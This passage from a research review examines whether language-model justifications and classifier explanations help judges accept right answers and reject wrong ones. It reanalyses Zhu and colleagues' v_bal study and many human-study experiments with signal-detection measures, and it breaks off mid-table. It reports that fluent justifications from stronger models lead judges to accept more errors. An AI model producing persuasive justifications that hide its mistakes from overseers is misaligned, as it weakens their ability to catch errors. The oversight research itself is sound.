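| Missed errors | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Caught errors | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Doubted answers | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
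| Trusted answers | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| v_bal | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

A judge who accepts everything is useless as an overseer, but one who never changes a verdict may be excellent and may simply not have needed the justification. Telling them apart requires looking at the separate cells.

A score above 0.5 doesn't prove that the justification helped, either. A judge who is right about any answer 80 per cent of the time, and whose mistakes are pure chance, would get a v_bal of 0.8 just by looking at the bare answers a second time, because they would again be right 80 per cent of the time in every cell. Real judges are more consistent than that, but the score still rises whenever people waver. To correct for this, a study could collect a second round of answer-only verdicts and compute v_bal for those as well.

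### Checking AI judges against students

Zhu and colleagues needed far more verdicts than people could provide, so they used three AI models, GPT-4.1-mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, as judges. To test whether the models could stand in for people, they recruited 19 university students who had passed a test of mathematics and English. The team chose 40 answers to competition problems, and each student judged eight with the justification and eight without, never seeing the same problem twice. The students had about three minutes per problem and couldn't use paper or a calculator. Their pay depended partly on accuracy.

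The students were right 83.6 per cent of the time without justifications and 80.9 per cent with them. The difference is about four verdicts out of roughly 144 in each condition, which chance could easily produce. The students were good enough at mathematics to judge the answers well without justifications, so the study provides little evidence about people who couldn't.

The AI judges' accuracy rose from 55 to 84.8 per cent when they saw the justifications and had to reply at once. Much of this gain may come from how the team chose the 40 answers. They took ten from each cell, using the AI judges' immediate answer-only verdicts, so these judges were bound to be right about half the time without justifications.

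Agreement between students and AI judges, measured by Cohen's κ (0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement), was 0.065 when the AI judges saw only the answer and gave an immediate verdict. It was 0.481 when they could write out their reasoning first, and 0.501 when they also saw a justification but gave an immediate verdict. Zhu and colleagues regard the agreement as high, though values near 0.5 usually count as moderate. Based on these results, the AI judges in the main experiments reasoned first when they saw only the answer and replied immediately when they also saw the justification, so the two conditions differ in the amount of reasoning as well as in the justification.

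### What happened as models improved

The experiments used 200 questions from each of five sets. GSM8K covers school arithmetic, and MATH500 covers competition mathematics. MMLU and the harder MMLU-Pro test academic knowledge, and TruthfulQA tests whether models repeat common misconceptions.

One experiment followed two small models, Tulu 3.1 and OLMo 2, through post-training, the stages that turn a raw text predictor into an assistant. Developers first train the model on example answers and then on pairs of answers in which one is preferred (preference training). A final stage produces the released model. These are Tulu's results on GSM8K:

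| Stage | Accuracy | v_bal | Missed errors | Caught errors | Doubted answers | Trusted answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw model | 0.324 | 0.737 | 0.703 | 0.897 | 0.633 | 0.716 |
| After example answers | 0.659 | 0.854 | 0.717 | 0.872 | 0.872 | 0.955 |
| After preference training | 0.822 | 0.823 | 0.602 | 0.824 | 0.889 | 0.977 |
| Released model | 0.882 | 0.839 | 0.656 | 0.830 | 0.897 | 0.974 |

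Zhu and colleagues tested each model on four of the question sets, and v_bal rose from the raw to the released model in all eight cases, by 0.05 to 0.13. These figures are more favourable than their conclusion that post-training greatly improves accuracy while v_bal stays flat or gets worse. But the gains came from correct answers, which judges became much better at recognising, with the average of the two correct-answer cells rising by 0.14 to 0.27. Judges became hardly any better at catching wrong answers, with the average of the two wrong-answer cells moving by between −0.09 and +0.03.

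Preference training is the most worrying step. On GSM8K, the judges' success with Tulu's missed errors fell from 0.717 to 0.602. Zhu and colleagues suggest that preference training makes all responses more fluent, including the wrong ones, which removes clues that something is wrong. At this step, v_bal fell for both models on GSM8K but rose on the other three question sets.

Across the two models and four question sets, preference training lowered the score in 14 of 16 wrong-answer cells and raised it in 14 of 16 correct-answer cells. This is roughly what one would see if the judges had become more willing to accept answers. To check, one can treat the average of the two correct-answer cells as a hit rate and 1 minus the average of the two wrong-answer cells as a false-alarm rate. For Tulu on GSM8K, the change was mostly in willingness to accept. The judges' ability to tell right answers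 from wrong (d′) fell from about 2.2 to 2.1, while their reluctance to accept (c) fell from −0.27 to −0.47.

### Do better models hide their errors?

A second experiment compared seven models from 2024 and 2025 on all five question sets. Three were small models (Tulu, OLMo and Llama 3.1), and the others were Qwen3, DeepSeek-V3, Llama 4 Maverick and Grok 4. Zhu and colleagues report that the most accurate models tended to have the lowest v_bal, mainly because judges did badly on those models' wrong answers.

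On MMLU, judges who read Grok 4's justifications rejected only 7 per cent of the missed errors and 20 per cent of the caught errors. They therefore accepted four out of five wrong answers that the answer-only judges had rejected. With OLMo's justifications, judges rejected 48 per cent of the missed errors and 84 per cent of the caught errors.

One reason to doubt that better models are simply better at covering up mistakes is that accurate models leave few errors to judge. DeepSeek-V3 was right on 98.5 per cent of MATH500, which would leave three wrong answers if it answered each of the 200 questions once. Zhu and colleagues don't report how many answers fell in each cell. The scores are too finely graded for three answers (one is 0.014), so the team probably collected several responses to each question, but the errors may still come from only a few questions. Half of v_bal depends on these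 errors, so the score could change a lot if the answer key were wrong on even one or two of those questions.

This can't explain Grok's results on MMLU, where 28 per cent of its answers were wrong. But stronger models also tend to fail on harder questions, which judges find harder too. Sorting answers by the answer-only verdict partly solves this problem, because it separates errors the judge could spot unaided from those the judge couldn't. Errors within a cell can still differ in difficulty. A missed error by OLMo may be an arithmetic slip that anyone would see in the working, while one by Grok may rest on an obscure fact.

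A better test would keep the question and the wrong answer the same and vary only who wrote the justification. Zhu and colleagues suggest that future work do something similar by giving judges identical justifications from different models.

The trend also has exceptions. On MATH500, Maverick was right 90 per cent of the time and had the highest v_bal of the seven models, 0.833. Grok, with 79 per cent accuracy, had about the same v_bal as Llama 3.1, with 47 per cent. On TruthfulQA, Qwen3 had the highest v_bal and was more accurate than the other three small models. Zhu and colleagues group Qwen3 with the frontier models, but the version tested has only 8 billion parameters.

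Some of the differences between scores may also be noise. The released Tulu model has a v_bal of 0.839 on GSM8K in the post-training experiment, 0.788 in the comparison of seven models and 0.757 as the baseline for the rewriting experiments below. Different samples or settings may explain this variation, but it makes gaps of a few hundredths between experiments hard to interpret.

### Rewriting the justifications

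Zhu and colleagues then tried to raise v_bal by rewriting the justifications of the three small models, Llama 3.1, Tulu and OLMo, without changing the answers. Changing the style didn't reliably raise it. They had Tulu rewrite each justification as numbered steps, in a formal style or in simpler language. On GSM8K, all three styles lowered v_bal for all three models, by 0.015 to 0.080. For Llama's missed errors, the judges' success rate fell by 18 or 19 points with every style. On the other question sets, the effects were small, some positive and some negative.

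Hedging also failed. The team ranked responses by the model's confidence and rewrote the least confident ones to sound unsure. They measured confidence in three ways: the probability the model assigned to its own words, the confidence it stated when asked, and the probability it assigned to its answer being true. If confidence had tracked correctness, hedging only some of the responses should have worked best. Usually, hedging none or all of them worked best, and the gain was typically below 0.02. The models were often confident in wrong answers or unsure of right ones, so a doubtful tone did little to help the judge tell them apart.

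Generating five responses and choosing one by its length, number of steps or confidence did not help either. On MATH500, choosing the response that Llama rated most likely to be true raised accuracy by 4 points but lowered v_bal by 0.05.

Two methods did work, and both used information from outside the original justification. For mathematics, reflect-and-rephrase compares the response with several other responses to the same question. Tulu identifies where they disagree, then rewrites the justification to make doubtful steps visible. This raised v_bal for all three models on both mathematics sets, by 0.024 to 0.083. The gains were often largest for wrong answers, as Zhu and colleagues point out, though OLMo's gain on MATH500 came mostly from correct ones. The method gave no consistent gain on factual questions, and it lowered v_bal by 0.069 for Tulu on TruthfulQA. Other responses to a factual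 question may well repeat the same mistake, whereas attempts at a calculation often disagree when one is wrong.

For factual questions, the team used oracle-rephrase. Tulu splits a justification into separate claims, and a stronger model (Claude Sonnet 4.5) marks each as correct, incorrect or impossible to verify. Tulu then adds a visible note beside any claim not marked correct. On MMLU and TruthfulQA, v_bal rose for all three models, by between 0.026 and 0.086.

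This result is less impressive than it sounds because the judge now has a second opinion from a model that could probably have answered most of the questions itself, and such an opinion would help in almost any form. The result does support Fok and Weld's main point that a justification is useful when it gives the judge something to check the answer against, and that a model can't always supply this from its own reasoning. A fairer test of both methods would compare the rewritten text with a bare statement of the same information, such as "four of the five other attempts reached a different answer".

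### Comparing v_bal with other measures

v_bal has the same weakness as subtracting the false-alarm rate from the hit rate. If H is the average of the two correct-answer cells and F is 1 minus the average of the two wrong-answer cells, then

v_bal = ½ + (H − F)/2

so it changes when judges move their bar, even if they discriminate no better or worse. The MMLU results include a clear case. OLMo has a v_bal of 0.654 and DeepSeek-V3 only 0.563, which suggests that OLMo's justifications are much more useful. But d′ calculated from the same cells is 0.80 for OLMo and 0.81 for DeepSeek. What differs is c, which is about 0 for OLMo and −1.39 for DeepSeek. Judges told right from wrong about equally well with either model, and accepted far more of what DeepSeek wrote. These are rough figures, since they average three judges and weight the cells equally, but they do undercut the ranking. The readiness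 to accept DeepSeek's answers is still a serious problem, because it lets most errors through.

If judges rate how likely each answer is to be right, instead of just accepting or rejecting it, researchers can use the area under the curve (AUC). They plot the hit rate against the false-alarm rate for every possible bar and measure the area beneath the line. The area equals the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counted as half, so 0.5 means no discrimination and 1 means perfect discrimination. It doesn't depend on where the judge sets the bar. If the two spreads are bell-shaped and equally wide, the area converts to d′:

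d′ = √2 × z(AUC)

A d′ of 1 corresponds to an area under the ROC curve of about 0.76. *Represented but misread* (2026) uses this conversion to score how well language models distinguish AI-written texts from human ones. It also describes a check that would suit experiments with people. The researchers told the models that 20, 50 or 80 per cent of the texts came from an AI, which should change how readily they label a text AI-written but should not change d′.

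When each judge has only one pair of rates, an alternative is A′, which doesn't assume bell curves and also runs from 0.5 to 1. *Towards a Signal Detection Based Measure for Assessing Information Quality* (2025) proposes A′ for the explanations that accompany recommendations.

Max Schemmer and colleagues took another approach in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (2023), with measures that require people to answer alone before they see the AI's answer. Relative AI reliance is how often people switch to the AI's answer when they were wrong at first and the AI was right. Relative self-reliance is how often they keep their own answer when they were right at first and the AI was wrong. According to *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, highlighted features raised relative AI reliance in Schemmer's experiment without lowering relative self-reliance, which would mean they helped people tell right answers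 from wrong ones.

Other explanations have moved the two rates in opposite directions. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance*, people were more likely to adopt correct advice when they saw similar examples than when they saw highlighted features. But they were less likely to keep their own correct answers with similar examples than with no explanation. Reporting only the first rate would have made the examples look like an improvement.

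On yes-or-no questions, Schemmer's two rates closely match two of Zhu's cells, doubted answers and caught errors. The first rate is a hit rate, and the second is 1 minus a false-alarm rate. Like the rates in Berger and colleagues' study, both cover only cases where the person at first disagreed with the AI.

| Measure | What the judge provides | Does it change if only the bar moves? |
|---|---|---|
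| d′ | Verdicts with and without explanations | No, if the spreads are bell-shaped and equally wide |
| Area under the curve | Graded ratings with and without explanations | No |
| v_bal | Verdicts on the same answers with and without explanations | Yes |
| Schemmer's two rates | An answer before the AI's advice and one after | Yes, in opposite directions |

Schemmer's rates leave out every case in which the person and the AI make the same mistake. These are the missed errors in v_bal, and a good explanation could help an overseer most here because nobody yet suspects that anything is wrong. d′ and the area under the curve include these errors when computed over all answers, but don't show them separately. Researchers who collect graded ratings of the same answers with and without explanations can report the change in the area, then examine the missed errors separately.

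## Studies of explanations for classifiers

Most experiments that tested AI explanations on people before 2025 used classifiers, with similar examples, highlights or heat maps as the explanations. In some of these experiments, explanations led people to accept more of the AI's answers, whether right or wrong. In others, explanations had almost no effect. A smaller group of studies found that explanations helped people catch errors. Much of this disagreement arises because the experiments gave people very different tasks.

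### Reviews and law-school questions

Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, found that in all eight earlier studies they looked at, the AI alone did better than people working with it. For their own study, they chose questions on which the AI was about as accurate as people, so that people couldn't gain much accuracy just by agreeing with it more often.

They recruited 1,626 people online and, after screening, had about 100 in each condition. Some judged whether 50 beer reviews were mostly positive or negative, and others did the same for 50 book reviews. The AI was right on 84 per cent of each set. A third group answered 20 logic questions from the LSAT, the entrance exam for American law schools, where the AI was right on 65 per cent. Participants worked in one of these conditions:

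- No AI.
- The AI's answer and its confidence, given as a percentage.
- The same, plus an explanation of the AI's answer. For reviews, this meant highlighting the words that most favoured the answer.
- The same, plus an explanation for the runner-up answer too.
- An adaptive version, which explained the runner-up only when the AI's confidence was low.

Most of the highlights came from LIME, but some groups saw phrases that a person had picked. No software at the time could explain LSAT answers well, so one of the researchers wrote short arguments, adapting a textbook for the right answers and making up arguments for the wrong ones.

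In every condition, people with the AI's help did better than either people or the AI alone, but adding explanations did not significantly improve their scores. On beer reviews, people scored 82 per cent alone, 89 per cent when they saw the AI's answer and confidence, and 88 per cent when they also saw highlights supporting that answer.

The overall scores hide two opposite effects. Explaining only the AI's answer raised accuracy when the AI was right, and on beer reviews and LSAT questions it lowered accuracy when the AI was wrong. A review has only two possible labels, so accuracy when the AI is right equals the hit rate (how often people accept a right answer), and accuracy when it is wrong equals 1 minus the false-alarm rate (how often they accept a wrong one). On beer reviews both rates therefore rose, as they would if people had simply become more willing to accept the AI's answers.

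With book reviews, by contrast, explaining the AI's answer improved accuracy by 5 per cent when the AI was wrong. Bansal and colleagues suggest that most of the AI's mistakes were obvious to most people, who then learned to rely on it less. In a sample of written comments, 30 per cent of the book-review participants said they mostly ignored the AI, compared with 11 per cent of the LSAT participants.

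There are two reasons for caution about the split. First, the AI got only 8 of the 50 reviews and 7 of the 20 LSAT questions wrong, and everyone doing a task saw the same ones. Testing a hundred people on those eight reviews gives a precise estimate for those reviews, but it doesn't show how people would do on others the AI gets wrong. Second, the comparison group also saw the AI's confidence, which already hints at which answers to doubt. This made it harder for the explanations to show a benefit than if that group had seen only the answers.

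The LSAT test was also a hard one for explanations, because the researcher wrote the arguments for wrong answers in the same tone and at the same length as the others, so they looked no different on the surface. Few participants seem to have used the explanations to check the AI's reasoning anyway. Of the 409 comments the team analysed, 17 mentioned doing so, and 29 mentioned using the explanations to skim the text faster.

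The adaptive version made people agree with the AI less often when its confidence was low. But their accuracy didn't rise significantly, perhaps because they also had to find the right answer themselves and notice the errors the AI made with high confidence.

### Toxic comments and guessed ages

Carton, Mei and Resnick (2020), in *Feature-Based Explanations Don’t Help People Detect Misclassifications of Online Toxicity*, found that explanations had almost no effect in either direction. A panel first rated comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages. Then 480 other people each read 48 comments and predicted what share of the panel had called each one toxic, choosing from four ranges. The researchers deliberately included many comments that the model had misjudged, so the model was right on only 37.5 per cent of the comments in the study.

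| | Model's prediction only | Prediction and highlights |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 52.5% | 52.4% |
| Agreement with the model | 53.5% | 53.3% |
| Seconds per comment | 11.9 | 10.0 |

Seeing the prediction helped people when the model was right and hurt them when it was wrong. Highlights did not significantly change this, and the only clear gain was in speed. The team designed the experiment to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a 5-point change in accuracy, so it would probably have detected a sizeable benefit.

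The model highlighted words it classified as toxic, so comments it labeled harmless often had no highlights. Highlights made people somewhat less likely to agree when the model labeled a comment toxic, and more likely to agree when it labeled one harmless. People could question the words that were highlighted, but when the model missed an insult, they had no evidence to question. The study also reports false positives and false negatives, but these only measure mistakes about toxicity, and someone who calls a toxic comment harmless may be following the model or overruling it. Written explanations may work better for this task. In *BiasX* (2023), an experiment with over 450 people, they helped moderators detect subtly toxic posts.

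Chu, Roy and Andreas (2020), in *Are Visual Explanations Useful?*, tested whether people notice when an explanation is plainly bad. They asked 1,058 people to guess the ages of faces in photographs. Most participants also saw a model's guess, and some of these also saw a heat map of the pixels that had supposedly mattered. Some heat maps came from the model itself and focused on details such as the skin around the eyes. Others came from a model that had learned to use the background, and others were random and highlighted areas away from the face.

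| What participants saw | Average error in years |
|---|---|
| Photograph only | 10.0 |
| Model's guess | 8.4 |
| Guess and genuine heat map | 8.0 |
| Guess and heat map from the flawed model | 8.5 |
| Guess and random heat map | 8.7 |

The differences between the last four rows could easily be due to chance. Bad heat maps also did not make people move significantly further from the model's guess, even when that guess was poor. When asked whether the explanations were reasonable and easy to understand, people rated the genuine maps 5.4 out of 7 and the random ones 4.7. One participant complained that the highlights were "totally out of whack, like on the wall".

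This result is weaker evidence against explanations than it seems. Every group saw guesses from the same good model, so a random heat map gave no clue whether a particular guess was wrong, and judges could ignore it without becoming less accurate. The experiment does suggest that people rarely treat a strange explanation as a warning, which is worrying if the explanation comes from a faulty model.

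### Judging birds by heat maps

*HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) comes closest to the scoring used here. It reports 19 studies with 50 people each. In one task, participants saw a photograph and an explanation of the model's prediction, then rated how confident they were that the prediction was correct. The study hid the name of the predicted class so that participants who knew about birds couldn't rely on that knowledge.

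The study tested four kinds of explanation. Grad-CAM makes a heat map of the regions that counted towards a prediction. BagNet adds up evidence from small patches of the image and shows it as a heat map. ProtoPNet matches parts of the photograph to parts of earlier photographs, and ProtoTree arranges such matches in a decision tree. The last two columns below are calculated from the group averages.

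| Explanation | Photographs | Correct predictions accepted | Wrong predictions accepted | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | Birds | 72.4% | 67.2% | 0.15 | −0.52 |
| BagNet | Birds | 75.6% | 57.6% | 0.50 | −0.44 |
| ProtoPNet | Birds | 73.2% | 53.6% | 0.53 | −0.35 |
| ProtoTree | Birds | 66.0% | 62.8% | 0.09 | −0.37 |
| Grad-CAM | Everyday objects | 70.8% | 55.2% | 0.42 | −0.34 |
| BagNet | Everyday objects | 66.0% | 64.4% | 0.04 | −0.39 |

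The study had no answer-only condition because, with the class name hidden, participants would have had nothing to judge. Their d′ would have been 0, so the d′ column shows roughly how much the explanations contributed, from nearly nothing to about half a standard deviation. Kim and colleagues attribute participants' tendency to accept answers to confirmation bias caused by the explanations. It could also come from an assumption that AI is usually correct, and this design can't separate the two causes.

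In a second task, participants saw explanations for four possible answers side by side and tried to pick the correct answer. With Grad-CAM heat maps for birds, they succeeded 71 per cent of the time when the model's prediction was right and 26 per cent when it was wrong, where guessing would succeed 25 per cent of the time. When asked instead which answer the model had predicted, they were right 69 per cent of the time for correct predictions and 54 per cent for wrong ones. The heat maps therefore gave people some help in identifying the model's prediction, but very little in judging whether it was correct.

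*On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) criticizes the study for showing participants the prototypes split up by class and without the model's own similarity scores, which is not how such models reach a decision. Kim and colleagues simplified the explanations because the full versions overwhelmed people in early trials. ProtoTree's full tree, for example, has 511 decision points.

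### Advice from a biased model

Highlighted words might reveal that a model is biased. Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kühl (2024), in *Explanations, Fairness, and Appropriate Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, asked people to read short biographies and decide whether each person was a professor or a teacher. The AI's mistakes followed gender stereotypes. One group saw gendered words highlighted, another saw job-related words highlighted, and a third saw no highlights. The AI's recommendations were the same in both highlight groups.

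Accuracy didn't differ significantly between the groups, and neither kind of highlight helped people overrule wrong recommendations rather than right ones. But the highlights changed which recommendations people overruled. People who saw gendered words thought the system less fair and more often went against the stereotype, for instance by classifying more women as professors, whether or not this was correct. People who saw job-related words did the reverse. Error rates for men and women moved closer together in the first group and further apart in the second. Someone who measured only the gap in error rates would have concluded that gendered highlights helped people find errors, when they had only changed how the errors were distributed between men and women.

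Clinicians may not do much better. Jabbour and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, gave 457 hospital clinicians descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure. Unaided, the clinicians were right 73 per cent of the time. A standard model raised this by 2.9 percentage points without explanations and 4.4 points with heat maps. A systematically biased model lowered it by 11.3 points without heat maps and 9.1 points with them. The heat maps may have helped a little in both cases, but the improvement with the biased model could be chance, and most of the loss in accuracy remained.

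### When an explanation makes checking cheap

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that people who accept an answer unchecked have often weighed the effort of checking against the benefit of being right. On this account, an explanation reduces overreliance only if it makes checking much less work. It can't do that when the task is easy, because people can already check the answer themselves, or when following the explanation takes as much effort as the task. In the second case, people will often accept the answer or ignore the AI. These two cases might account for all the earlier studies in which explanations failed to reduce overreliance.

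To test this, the team ran five experiments with 731 people. Most participants had to find which of four exits led out of a maze, with help from a simulated AI that was right exactly 80 per cent of the time. Some saw only the AI's chosen exit. Others also saw its path drawn on the maze, or written directions such as "left, up, right". The path was a real way out when the AI was right, but went through a wall when it was wrong. Each explanation of a wrong answer therefore contained proof of the error, which ordinary heat maps don't guarantee.

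| Maze | Drawn path, compared with answer only | Written directions, compared with answer only |
|---|---|---|
| Easy (10 × 10) | No clear difference | No clear difference |
| Medium (25 × 25) | No clear difference | No clear difference |
| Hard (50 × 50) | Less overreliance | No clear difference |

In a further experiment with hard mazes, the path changed colour after crossing a wall, which made errors even easier to see. Nobody accepted a wrong answer, but only 15 people saw this version. In another experiment, people accepted fewer wrong answers when a correct answer earned them 50 cents instead of 1 cent. The drawn path reduced overreliance in that experiment too.

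In the hard mazes, the paths probably helped people tell right answers from wrong ones, because overreliance fell and overall accuracy rose. Lower overreliance alone could have meant that people had become suspicious of every answer, but the AI was usually right, so general suspicion would normally have lowered accuracy.

The results don't fit the theory perfectly. The team had predicted that drawn paths would also help in medium mazes, but found no clear effect. The theory doesn't specify in advance how much effort an explanation has to save, which makes it easy to fit to past results. A final experiment partly measured the benefit separately by asking people how much pay they would give up for an explanation. They gave up more for drawn paths than for written directions, and more in medium mazes than in easy ones.

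The colour-changing path is also of limited practical use, because software that can detect where a path crosses a wall could reject the wrong answer without asking anyone. The plain path doesn't require this detection, so it is the more useful result. In an interview for Stanford HAI's *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?* (2023), Vasconcelos acknowledged that developers had few techniques that took much less work to check than the task itself, and said, "Maybe we need to build some."

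### Attention maps and typical examples

Two studies of real systems also found benefits. Alipour, Schulze and colleagues (2020), in *A Study on Multimodal and Interactive Explanations for Visual Question Answering*, used a system that answers questions about pictures, such as "What is the man doing?" Ninety people saw each picture and question and predicted whether the system would answer correctly. Five groups of 15 also saw explanations in some rounds, including maps of the regions the system attended to, outlines of objects, and short texts. After each prediction, everyone saw the system's answer and the correct one.

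People given explanations predicted more accurately than those without. The gain was clear when the system was wrong (p < 0.0001) but uncertain when it was right (p = 0.061). Because accuracy rose in both cases, people hadn't merely become more pessimistic about the system. The p-values are probably too low, though, since the test compared over 10,000 predictions from only 90 people. Some of the explanations also used picture descriptions written by people, so they contained information that didn't come from the system.

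Participants made their predictions before seeing the system's answer, so they had nothing to accept or reject. Knowing which questions a system will get wrong helps people decide when to consult it, but recognising a wrong answer is a different task, since the answer may look much more convincing once it is on the screen. The ratings gave some sign of this danger, as people who found an explanation more helpful tended to predict less accurately when the system was wrong.

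Ford and Keane (2025), in *Feature-Guided Neighbor Selection for Non-Expert Evaluation of Model Predictions*, studied example-based explanations. They showed handwritten numerals in Kannada, a southern Indian script, to 98 English speakers who didn't know it. For each of 36 numerals, half of which the classifier had misclassified, participants saw three examples from the predicted class and rated how correct the prediction was from 1 to 5.

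The usual method picks the examples most similar to the numeral being classified. This is unhelpful when the classifier is wrong, because the wrong class may contain a few oddly written numerals that look like the misread one. Ford and Keane's method instead picks examples that are typical of the predicted class in the regions that matter most for recognising that class. If the classifier has misread the numeral, the mismatch is easier to see.

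| | Most similar examples | Typical examples |
|---|---|---|
| Rating of correct predictions | 4.35 | 4.33 |
| Rating of wrong predictions | 2.83 | 2.49 |
| Seconds per numeral | 15.7 | 12.9 |

People became more doubtful of wrong predictions and hardly changed their view of correct ones, which suggests they got better at telling the two apart rather than more doubtful overall. Their trust in the system didn't change, and they didn't find the typical examples more helpful, so questionnaires would have missed the improvement. The study didn't test people who saw only the answer, so it shows that one kind of example is better than another, but not how much either adds. Handwritten numerals on a clean background are also unusually easy to compare.

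### When people already know the answer is wrong

In *How Useful Are the Machine-Generated Interpretations to General Users?*, Shen and Huang (2020) showed 150 people images that a classifier had mislabelled. With heat maps, accuracy fell from 81 to 73 per cent in one experiment and from 73 to 63 per cent in another. These results might seem to offer the strongest evidence that explanations make people worse at finding errors.

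But these participants already knew the true label and that the classifier was wrong. They had to guess which of five wrong labels it had chosen. This tests simulatability, and a person could fail it while being excellent at rejecting wrong answers. The heat maps clearly made people's guesses worse for only two kinds of error, where the classifier had confused two things that look alike or had judged an object by its background. In the look-alike cases, people without heat maps did well, perhaps by looking at the whole picture and choosing the label that resembled it most.

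### Harm that outlasts the task

Discrimination scores cover only the answers people judge during the experiment. *Don't Be Fooled* (Spitzer et al., 2024) also examined what happened afterwards. In this study of 160 people, some participants received correct AI advice with an incorrect explanation. They picked up faulty reasoning from the explanations and did worse when they later did the task without the AI.

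A judge who accepts such advice scores a hit, because the answer is right. If the explanation persuades the judge to accept more correct answers, it may even raise d′. The harm appears only in a later test without the AI, and none of the other experiments described here included such a test. The harm matters most for people who are supposed to be learning, such as medical trainees and students.

### What separates the results

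None of the three main positive studies fully tests whether explanations help people accept right answers and reject wrong ones. Vasconcelos and colleagues included an answer-only condition but didn't use a real AI. Ford and Keane tested a real classifier without an answer-only condition. In the study by Alipour and colleagues, participants judged the system before seeing its answers. Differences in the tasks could therefore explain some of the success.

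Across these studies, explanations helped most when a wrong answer came with a sign of the error that people could see without special knowledge. Anyone can see that a line goes through a wall, or that three typical numerals look nothing like the one being classified. Highlighted words in a beer review don't provide such a sign, because a mixed review contains words that support either label. A heat map on a bird's wing doesn't reveal the error to someone who doesn't know how the species differ.

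Alipour and colleagues' result is harder to reconcile with the other studies, since their attention maps closely resemble the heat maps that failed elsewhere. The most likely reason is that participants knew which part of the picture the system should use. If the question is what the man is doing and the map highlights a tree, the system's answer is probably wrong. People guessing an age or checking a bird species don't know what the map should highlight. An experiment could test this by telling half the participants which part of each picture matters.

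A visible sign of error also isn't enough if finding it takes too long. Written directions through a maze contain the same proof as a drawn path, but they didn't help. Saving effort, though, is useful only if it makes checking easier. The highlights in Carton and colleagues' study saved about two seconds per comment, and those in Bansal and colleagues' helped some people skim, but people didn't judge better in either study.

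Finally, explanations help only if people wouldn't have caught the errors anyway and have a reason to look for them. Drawn paths made no difference in easy mazes, where people could find the way out themselves. In hard mazes, people caught more errors when more money was at stake, so an explanation that works in a well-paid experiment may help less when a reviewer has hundreds of cases to clear.

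## Studies of explanations written by language models

Explanations in most classifier studies pointed to evidence such as a word, a patch of an image or an earlier case. A language model's written explanation can also include facts and steps that a judge might check. But the model can write just as fluently in support of a wrong answer.

In an early study published in 2024, Chenglei Si and colleagues had 80 online workers check factual claims. Workers who read a language model's explanations were faster than those who used a search engine, and about as accurate, but they tended to accept explanations that were wrong. The study had only 16 people in each condition. Later experiments have been larger and varied more of what people see.

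### Explanations, sources and contradictions

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, gave 308 American adults eight factual questions each, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. A fictional assistant called Theta answered each question, and half of its answers were wrong. Each answer appeared alone, with a one-paragraph explanation, with three links to sources, or with both. The researchers had ChatGPT write explanations arguing for both the right and the wrong answer to every question, so explanations for right and wrong answers read much alike.

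The last two columns below follow from the published acceptance rates.

| What came with the answer | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | −0.33 | −0.61 |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | −0.17 | −0.86 |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 0.15 | −0.55 |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 0.10 | −0.79 |

A negative d′ means that people accepted wrong answers more often than correct ones. This happened because Kim and colleagues kept only questions that fewer than half of the people in a pilot study answered correctly, so the wrong answer usually looked more plausible.

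Explanations clearly made people more willing to accept answers, but did not clearly improve discrimination. Acceptance rose by 11 points for correct answers and by less than 5 for wrong ones. That gap does not by itself show better discrimination, because people were already accepting most of the wrong answers, and lowering the bar for acceptance by the same amount changes a rate less when it is already high. If we treat the verdicts as independent, d′ rose by about one standard error (the typical size of a chance fluctuation), while c fell by about three.

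Sources, by contrast, raised d′ by almost half a standard deviation and hardly moved c, even though 189 of the 308 people never clicked a link. When Theta was wrong, people who clicked reached the right answer 37 per cent of the time, compared with 24 per cent for those who didn't. People who click may be more careful anyway, so the links may not explain the whole difference. When an explanation accompanied the sources, the threshold for accepting an answer fell again and d′ didn't improve.

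Three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. In the one about Brazil, the answer was yes, but the populations given were around 213 million for Brazil and around 430 million for South America, so Brazil had about half. People accepted the wrong answer in 70 per cent of cases when the explanation contradicted itself, 83 per cent when it was consistent and 73 per cent when there was no explanation. So the contradictions roughly cancelled the harm that an explanation did, but people still usually accepted an answer that its own explanation refuted. There were only three such questions, and some other feature of them could also account for the difference.

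An exploratory analysis in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) suggests that written explanations made people worse at telling correct AI predictions from wrong ones. People followed correct predictions more often than wrong ones, and the gap was widest when they saw the prediction without an explanation. Explanations made them follow the AI more often, and much of the increase was on wrong predictions. Overall accuracy barely changed.

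iStart's *AI explanations may do more harm than good* describes an experiment in which people evaluated ideas with advice from an AI. Those who saw written explanations became especially likely to follow its recommendations to reject an idea, and some of these were wrong. Someone who counted only how many ideas people approved would have thought the explanations made people more critical.

### Exam problems people could not solve

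Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, wanted participants who lacked the skill to find the answer but knew enough to follow an explanation, whereas Kim and colleagues' participants lacked a particular fact. They recruited high-school graduates online and gave them mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from the entrance exam for the Indian Institutes of Technology. Each person judged eight answers from the reasoning model DeepSeek R1, four right and four wrong, and earned 25 cents for each correct verdict. Four of the problems were the same for everyone.

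The researchers assigned 25 people to each of five conditions:

- The answer only.
- The answer and R1's full reasoning trace.
- The answer and a summary of the trace, written by a second model.
- The answer and a post-hoc explanation of why it was right, written by a third model.
- The answer and a two-sided explanation, with arguments for and against it.

Here are the published acceptance rates, with d′ and c worked out from them.

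| Condition | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
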